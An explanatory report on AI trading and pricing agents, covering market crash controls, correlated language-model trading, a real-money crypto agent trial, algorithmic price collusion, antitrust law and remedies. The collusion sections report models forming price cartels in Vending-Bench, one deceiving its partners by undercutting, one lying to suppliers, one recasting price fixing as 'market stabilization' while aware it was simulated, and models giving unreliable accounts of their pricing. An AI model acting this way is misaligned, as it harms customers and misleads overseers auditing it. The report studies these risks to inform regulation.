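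Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering kill switches for AI trading. Shutting off every firm that uses a certain model would remove buyers as well as sellers.

### Price bands, halts and cancelled trades

Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. In the first cascade, a floor of $95 would stop the fall while six programs were still waiting to sell, giving buyers time to arrive.

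Price bands prevent trades at prices as low as a cent, but pausing many securities at once also causes confusion. On August 24, 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 US stocks and exchange-traded funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, so while those shares were paused, traders struggled to value the fund and were reluctant to buy it.

A wider rule halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. The five-second pause in 2010 is the most striking evidence that halts work, although buyers might have returned without it.

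Halts can also encourage selling, since investors who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell through both levels on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system. The two levels were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed for the day.

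Cancelling trades afterwards helps people who sold at absurd prices, at the expense of those who bought. Suppose a trader buys a share for $35 during a crash and quickly sells it for $80. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has to buy a replacement, perhaps for $95, and loses $15. Traders who fear this may stay away when buyers are most needed. In 2010 the exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the crash, so traders could not have known in advance which trades would be cancelled. US regulators have since approved clearer thresholds.

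### Trading in batches

Exchanges could instead change how they match orders. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then complete all possible trades at one price.

Their main argument is that batch auctions make it harder for fast traders to profit from outdated offers. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $100.05 when news makes it worth $101. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, but many fast traders try to buy first, and if one succeeds, it gains 95 cents at the market maker's expense. Market makers cover these losses by charging all investors more. In a batch auction, being a thousandth of a second faster rarely matters. If the old offer is still there, the fast traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price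 towards $101.

Budish and colleagues studied brief price gaps between the E-mini and SPY. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Traders' heavy spending on speed mostly changed which of them made that profit.

The evidence that batches would reduce crashes is weaker. Batches would stretch the ten-step cascade to about a second, which is too short for a person to react but might let other programs bid. They would also delay every trade slightly and complicate trading across exchanges that run on different schedules. Taiwan's stock exchange used batches for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

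### How much trading AI agents do

Official assessments suggest that few financial firms let AI agents act with much freedom. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered their use in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so the share of respondents with agents that trade could be much smaller.

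The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that the share of algorithmic trading patent applications involving AI had risen from 19% in 2017 to over 50% each year since 2020. Patents indicate interest, but many never lead to a product. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned the same year that AI could make markets move together more, but noted that authorities had little data on AI use. It has since drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly.

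### Do AI traders make the same mistakes?

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, is concerned about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether such models make similar trades. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. They then measured how similar the remaining parts were. If N traders each have a leftover part with variance v, and the average correlation between traders is r, the variance of their average is:

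(1 − r) × v / N + r × v

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join, so with the measured values (v = 0.021 and r of about 0.48), the variance can't fall below 0.010. With ten independent traders, it would be 0.002.

More capable models behaved more alike, and using models from different companies made no significant difference. This suggests switching providers may do little to solve Barr's problem. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models and overlap heavily, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

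Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value, and replacing more of them brought prices closer still. In a second version, every model received eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only language models, prices were then five to seven times further from the true value than with only random traders.

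That test was severe because the comments all agreed and told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so it partly tested how readily they follow instructions. Real traders also read different sources, and some would profit from betting against the error.

Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied other traders less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely adopted whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. These results are compatible, because traders who never copy one another will still sell together if they have all read the same false report and interpret it the same way.

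### What happened with real money

The largest trial with real money ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their users' money. The agents all used the same model, but users chose their own settings and strategies.

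On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, without communicating with each other. Each purchase raised the price and volume that the others saw. In one cascade, 438 agents sold another token, typically less than ten seconds apart. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 cascades in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes.

They also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token, and concluded that different instructions can make agents behave differently even when they all use the same model. But a period with one purchase and a hundred sales would count, so the figure is little evidence that buyers could absorb the selling.

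Only 16.2% of the agents made a profit, and the median agent lost about half its money, according to the group's later report, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). A 2.3% fee on every trade made it harder to profit. Elsewhere, most of the six models in a contest called Alpha Arena lost real money, but *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents in live markets often did better than buying and holding.

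The later report also covers a second group of agents, which traded mostly with play money at live prices. They typically took positions five times as large as the money they put up, however volatile the market was. The exchange automatically closes such a position if it loses too much, which happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most volatile. Having agents state how far a position was from being closed didn't help, as those that did so had positions closed this way more often.

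A fixed rule of selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. The rule is good advice for one agent but could be dangerous if every agent followed it. If 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour and each set a stop 2% below its purchase price, many of the stops would be close together, as in the last rows of the cascade table. The trial couldn't measure this effect because play-money orders can't move prices. A firm with many agents should vary their stops and limit how much they can sell together.

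### Whether AI traders make markets more fragile

Older automated traders made share trading cheaper on ordinary days. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011), studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated quotes in 2003, which reached different stocks at different times. Algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. The first simulation by Ross and colleagues suggests that language models could also help correct prices.

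Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility, and that this may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is testing for herding in simulated markets, including one in which AI agents manage portfolios. Even well-informed agents may not correct prices. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research in which such agents could instead coordinate to exploit investors who follow trends.

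Both sides can be right, because one describes ordinary days and the other rare ones. A market could have better prices on 999 days and a much worse crash on the thousandth. The evidence for better prices is stronger because it includes real markets, while the evidence for crashes comes mostly from simulations and a small market in joke currencies. But so few agents trade freely that the lack of crashes so far is only weak evidence of safety, so it makes sense to strengthen market-wide controls before their numbers grow.

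### Would a duty to quote prices help?

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of resting orders (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). One response would be to require market makers to keep quoting prices during a crash.

A market maker's duty to quote prices does little if any price satisfies it, because the market maker could comply at almost no risk with a stub quote, such as a bid of one cent. The SEC banned stub quotes in late 2010. For large stocks, market makers' quotes must now stay within 8% of the best price for most of the day. But this limit moves with the market, so a market maker can bid $92 when the best price is $100, and $84.64 once the best price has fallen to $92.

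A stricter duty could be very expensive for market makers. If they had to buy $4 billion of contracts just before a 5% fall, they would lose $200 million. They could wait for the recovery and make a profit if the fall were a mistake, as in 2010, but they could go bankrupt if it were the start of a real crisis, and they can't tell which it is while it's happening. A market maker would also probably withdraw if quoting might cost it $5 million and the penalty for withdrawing were $1 million. EU rules require market makers to quote for at least half of the trading day, but excuse them during extreme market-wide volatility.

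A limited duty is more realistic. In the cascade, doubling the market's depth stopped the fall after one sale, so a market maker might need to buy only a small amount if it acts early. An exchange could pay market makers to buy up to a fixed quantity close to the last price, and it could pause trading once they had bought that much. Market makers would know in advance the most they would have to buy, and the pause would give other buyers time to decide whether the lower price was a bargain. The payments would come from trading fees, so investors would pay slightly more on ordinary days for some protection against sudden falls.

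## Keeping sellers' agents from fixing prices

Investors benefit when market makers stand by their quotes. But if two sellers can rely on each other to keep prices high, their customers pay more.

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell the same phone case, which costs each of them $4. A hundred buyers want one case each and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge $10 or $8. The table gives their profits, with shop A's first.

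| | B charges $10 | B charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $10** | $300, $300 | $0, $400 |
| **A charges $8** | $400, $0 | $200, $200 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both shops charge $8 and each earns $200. If both had committed to pay a $150 penalty for undercutting, a shop that undercut would earn $250 after the penalty, less than the $300 it earns when both charge $10. Any penalty above $100 makes the $10 price stable, and a penalty above $200 makes charging $10 the better choice even for a shop that expects its rival to undercut.

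The shops gain $100 each, and the buyers together pay $200 more. The shops' agreement is the same kind of side-payment contract that rescued the bicycle sale. In a real market the harm would be larger, because some people would stop buying at $10.

### Keeping prices high without an enforceable contract

Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract, so sellers need something else to discourage undercutting.

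| Method | What keeps prices high | What an investigator can find |
|---|---|---|
| Express agreement | A promise, usually backed by a threat to cut prices in return | Messages between the sellers |
| Shared pricing service | One program recommends prices to competing sellers, sometimes using their private data | Contracts with the service and the data it collects |
| Published pricing rule | Each seller knows that its rival will match any cut | The rule itself, which is usually legal |
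| Tacit collusion by learning | Each program has learned that undercutting doesn't pay | Only the prices and the programs |

A threat to cut prices can replace the penalty if the shops compete repeatedly. Undercutting gains a shop $100 in the first round. If its rival then charges $8 for two rounds, the undercutter can earn at most $200 in each instead of $300, so it loses $200 over those two rounds. Undercutting would still be worthwhile only if the shop valued a dollar in the next round at less than about 62 cents now. A shop whose software changes prices every hour has no reason to discount the next round that much.

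A published rule can have the same effect without any contact between the shops. Suppose A promises to match any lower price within a minute. If B cuts its price to $8, it takes A's customers for one minute and then shares them at the lower price. B would earn about $200 a day instead of $300, so it keeps its price at $10. If B publishes the same rule, A has no reason to cut its price either. Both shops have then made conditional commitments. Shoppers may take the promises as a sign of low prices.

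Prices can also rise when some sellers can change them faster than others. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online shops selling allergy drugs. Some shops could change their prices every hour and others only once a week, and the slower shops charged more. A slow shop gains little from a price cut if its rival's software will respond within the hour.

### Agents that propose cartels by email

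Express agreements are the easiest to recognise, and language models have made many in simulations. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by Andon Labs, models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year with the goal of making as much money as possible. They can email one another.

In one game in July 2026, the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If 90 customers a day each bought a bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices were equal, each model would have made $19.50 a day at the agreed price, while Sol would have made $57.60 at $2.14. The agreement had no penalty for undercutting, so, as with the honest exchange in the prisoner's dilemma, each model could make more by breaking it.

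Models differ greatly in their willingness to collude. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. These three models still lied to suppliers, so a model that refuses to join a cartel isn't necessarily honest in other dealings. They played only four arena games, all against one another, and might behave differently against a rival that keeps proposing a cartel.

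Newer models haven't always behaved better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But in five arena games, Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel. In one run it called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

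Fable 5 also knew it was in a simulation, and it might be more careful with real customers. But sellers' agents have proposed cartels elsewhere. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* quotes messages from a simulated auction in which sellers suggested minimum prices and asked one another not to undercut them.

A firm can prevent most of this by giving its pricing agent no way to contact competitors. If the agent has to email other businesses, a program should hold any message to a competitor that mentions prices until a person has read it. Even a proposal that the competitor rejects can cause legal trouble, because the US Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as an unfair method of competition.

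### Learning to collude without talking

Blocking messages between agents won't stop them from keeping prices high if they can learn to do so just by watching each other's prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the standard demonstration of this. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation.

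Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two sellers' prices from the previous round. That made 225 possible situations. For each one, the program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, or 3,375 estimates in total. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on. After every round, it updated the estimate for the price it had used.

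Two such programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make compared with competitive sellers. In the phone-case example, that would give each shop between $270 and $290. With four sellers, the share was still more than half.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other. The second program responded by lowering its own price, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few rounds. Nobody had programmed this punishment, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices. They also found collusion when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand.

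One objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, and the random prices would lose money during that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program might then face a rival unlike the one it trained against. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors may also be able to exploit such programs.

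A second objection is that high prices don't always come from punishment. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argue in *Collusion by Mistake* that programs can charge too much because they stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers still pay too much, but this problem could disappear as the programs improve, while collusion backed by punishment would not.

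### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes that would suggest software, such as a station starting to change its prices more often and respond faster to competitors. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

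Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In a 2020 version of the study, margins in areas with two stations didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. For a station that had been making 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

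The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But a station might have bought the software because its market was already changing, so the researchers used adoption by a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt it. This method works only if the brand didn't make other changes at the same time that affected margins, such as new instructions to station managers.

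The study also does not establish that separate programs learned to collude, because competing stations might have bought their software from the same company. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article about the study with the same title, describe how a software supplier could act as the hub of a cartel among its customers. The data show that margins rose, but a regulator would need to examine the software and contracts to find out why.

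### Whether language models collude too

Language models can set prices without years of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a market similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received recent prices, sales and profits, along with its own notes, then chose a price and updated the notes.

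The agents soon charged more than competitive sellers would, although their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording affected their prices. Agents told not to do anything that would undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales, though both groups charged more than the competitive price.

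The agents that set the highest prices often wrote about avoiding a price war. When the researchers planted that concern in an agent's notes, its prices rose. A firm's price also tended to follow its rival's earlier price, as would happen if the agents were punishing undercutting.

But *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove punishment, because a seller may match a rival's price cut just to win back customers. To tell the difference, a researcher has to make one agent undercut the other and check whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable. High prices alone don't show how an agent would have responded to a cut.

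Later studies have repeated the basic finding with other models. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and found that some kept prices above the competitive level. Agents can also avoid competing without matching prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes firms that each sold several products and learned to divide the products among themselves. If one shop sells only phone cases and the other only chargers, each can charge a monopoly price, and an investigator will have no two prices for the same product to compare.

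These results may not carry over to real markets, where competing firms will use different models, data and instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for usually pairing identical or nearly identical agents. Differences in patience matter, for example, because an agent focused mainly on this week's sales will undercut a more patient rival, which can do little to stop it.

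There is little public data on how language-model sellers behave in real markets, because firms began using them only recently. For now, a firm should assume that its agent could learn to collude, and should test it against several different rivals, including one that undercuts it.

### Traders who hold back

Traders in financial markets collude by trading less than they would if they competed. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each buys what is best for itself given the other's purchases, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price reaches $106.67, and each makes about $11,100. If they hold back and buy 2,500 each, the price reaches only $105, and each makes $12,500.

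Either trader could make about $14,000 by buying 3,750 shares while the other held back, so each has the same temptation to cheat as the sellers in the phone-case market. The people who sell to them lose out, getting $105 a share instead of $106.67. Other investors also learn less from the price, since it stays further from what the share is worth.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this problem with simulated traders that used Q-learning. The traders earned more than competitive ones would have, without communicating or being told to collude. When other investors' trades were a small part of the market, the traders could use the price to detect cheating. An unexpectedly large rise suggested that one of them had bought too much, and the others traded aggressively for a while in response.

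When other investors traded heavily, it was much harder to tell from the price who had bought what, so punishment couldn't work. The programs still held back, but this was collusion by mistake. After an aggressive trade happened to lose money, a program tended to avoid such trades from then on, even though they would have been profitable on average.

The simulated markets had only a few traders, all well informed and using the same simple method. In a real market, a new trader who saw the share at $105 could buy more and take the remaining profit. The results are therefore more worrying for assets that few firms trade or understand. Dou and colleagues didn't test language models, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* uses the same standard model of trading on private information to test whether language-model agents punish one another.

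### The law when nobody agreed to anything

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it generally doesn't prohibit a firm from watching its rivals and choosing a high price by itself. Agents that agree on prices by email therefore create much more legal risk for their principals than agents that each arrive at a high price alone, although customers may pay the same.

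Shared pricing services fall between these cases. The best known is RealPage, which sold software that recommended rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024. According to Common Dreams, the department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that RealPage used it to train and run the software that recommended rents to all of them. Each landlord dealt with RealPage, so they didn't need to negotiate with one another.

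RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the settlement, RealPage can't use competitors' private, sensitive data to set rents, and it can't train its models on data from active leases (MLex, 2026, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*). It must also redesign some pricing features, accept a monitor and cooperate in the government's case against property managers (Reed Smith, *Algorithmic Pricing Under Pressure*).

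One of the landlords in that case, LivCor, settled too. The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), filed in June, contains no finding or admission of wrongdoing, so neither settlement decides whether the way landlords used the software was illegal. Critics also object that RealPage can still use public data. Common Dreams quotes one of them, Hepner: "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

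Whether competitors share private data can matter a lot in an antitrust case. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in August 2025 for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Using the same supplier wasn't enough to make them a cartel. The software didn't pass one hotel's confidential information to another, and the hotels remained free to reject its recommendations.

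California has since changed its law on shared pricing software through AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as one that has at least two users and uses competitors' data to set prices or other commercial terms. The definition quoted in Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms* does not distinguish between public and private data.

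AB 325 prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes two further changes. Anyone who coerces another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices can be liable, and plaintiffs need less detail to get a conspiracy claim past an early motion to dismiss. Two shops that gave public competitor prices to the same language model might be using a common pricing algorithm, but that wouldn't break the law without an agreement or coercion.

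New York went further, but only for housing, becoming the first state to ban algorithmic pricing tools in setting residential rents, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). The ban took effect in December 2025. RealPage had already sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). In January 2026, the state asked the court to dismiss the case. Perlman (2026), in *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*, reported in February that RealPage was opposing the request.

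EU law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices.

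But EU law also lets firms adapt to what they see competitors doing. If two shops run separate agents on public prices and both agents learn that undercutting is unprofitable, neither the EU nor the US has a clear rule against it. This gap makes sense because a court can order a shop to stop emailing its rival but can't sensibly order it to ignore the rival's prices, and a judge who decided what the shop should have charged would be acting as a price regulator.

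The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning certain kinds of pricing program, such as those that punish rivals for cutting prices, rather than looking for an agreement between sellers. The ban would cover tacit collusion, but enforcing it would require finding out what the programs do.

### What each remedy would catch

| Remedy | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
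| Ban on sharing private data | Pricing services that pool competitors' information | Agents that learn from public prices |
| Reading agents' messages and reasoning | Cartels proposed in words | Agents that collude without describing it |
| Testing how agents respond to price cuts | Punishment of undercutting | Prices that stay high without punishment, and agents that behave differently in tests |
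| Limits on how quickly prices can change | Instant matching | Slow, patient retaliation |
| Buyers' agents that compare more sellers | High prices that survive because few buyers shop around | Cartels that include every seller the agents can find |

Reading what an agent writes takes little effort and would have caught the cartels in Vending-Bench, but it is much weaker against tacit collusion. Lee and Park compared models' stated reasons for their prices with what actually affected those prices. The most collusive model wrote openly about its cooperative intent, but its explanations of how it set prices were unreliable. The model with the most reliable explanations still charged more than the competitive price. An auditor could read a completely accurate explanation and find no sign of a plan to collude.

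A regulator could learn more by running copies of both shops' agents, forcing A to charge $8 for a round, then letting it choose freely again and watching B. If B stays at $10, it isn't punishing anyone, and the high price must have another cause. If B cuts its price and keeps competing for customers, it is behaving like an ordinary competitor. If B cuts its price for two rounds and both agents then return to $10, as the programs did in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the regulator has good evidence of enforcement.

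The regulator would need access to both firms' agents and a realistic simulation of their market. It would also have to repeat the test whenever a firm changed its model or instructions. An agent that recognises the simulation, as Fable 5 did, may respond differently in a real shop.

Limiting the speed of price changes would weaken the matching rule. If a shop had to keep its price for a day, an undercutter would earn $400 before its rival could respond. But two days of retaliation would still cost it $200, so a patient shop wouldn't undercut. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must publish the next day's price in advance and keep it for 24 hours. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that the stations learned to coordinate anyway, led by the largest chain. Advance publication may have helped them by showing everyone what the leader intended.

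Buyers' agents could make undercutting more profitable by comparing prices. In the phone-case example, all 100 buyers compare prices. If only 40 did and the other 60 stayed evenly divided between the shops, a shop that cut its price to $8 would sell 70 cases and earn $280, less than the $300 it earns at $10. The price would therefore stay high even without collusion. Cutting the price to $8 raises a shop's profit only if more than half of the buyers compare prices.

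An agent can compare prices for every purchase with almost no effort from its user. It can also find more sellers, which makes a cartel harder to hold together because each member has more to gain by undercutting the rest. If four shops all charged $10, for example, each would earn $150, but one that undercut the others could earn $400. Agents weaken cartels this way only if they actually search. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, most agents contacted only a few businesses and strongly favoured the first offer they received.

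Wider search can also help a cartel, because public prices let sellers see at once when someone undercuts them. A buyer's agent could prevent this by asking for private quotes. If seller B privately offers seller A's customers a price of $8, A sees only that it has lost some sales and can't be sure why. The buyer's agent could make undercutting more tempting by combining orders from many users, so that one secret discount wins a hundred sales. Each seller's agent would then have to decide whether to give up a certain gain today to protect an understanding that it can't be sure the others are keeping.
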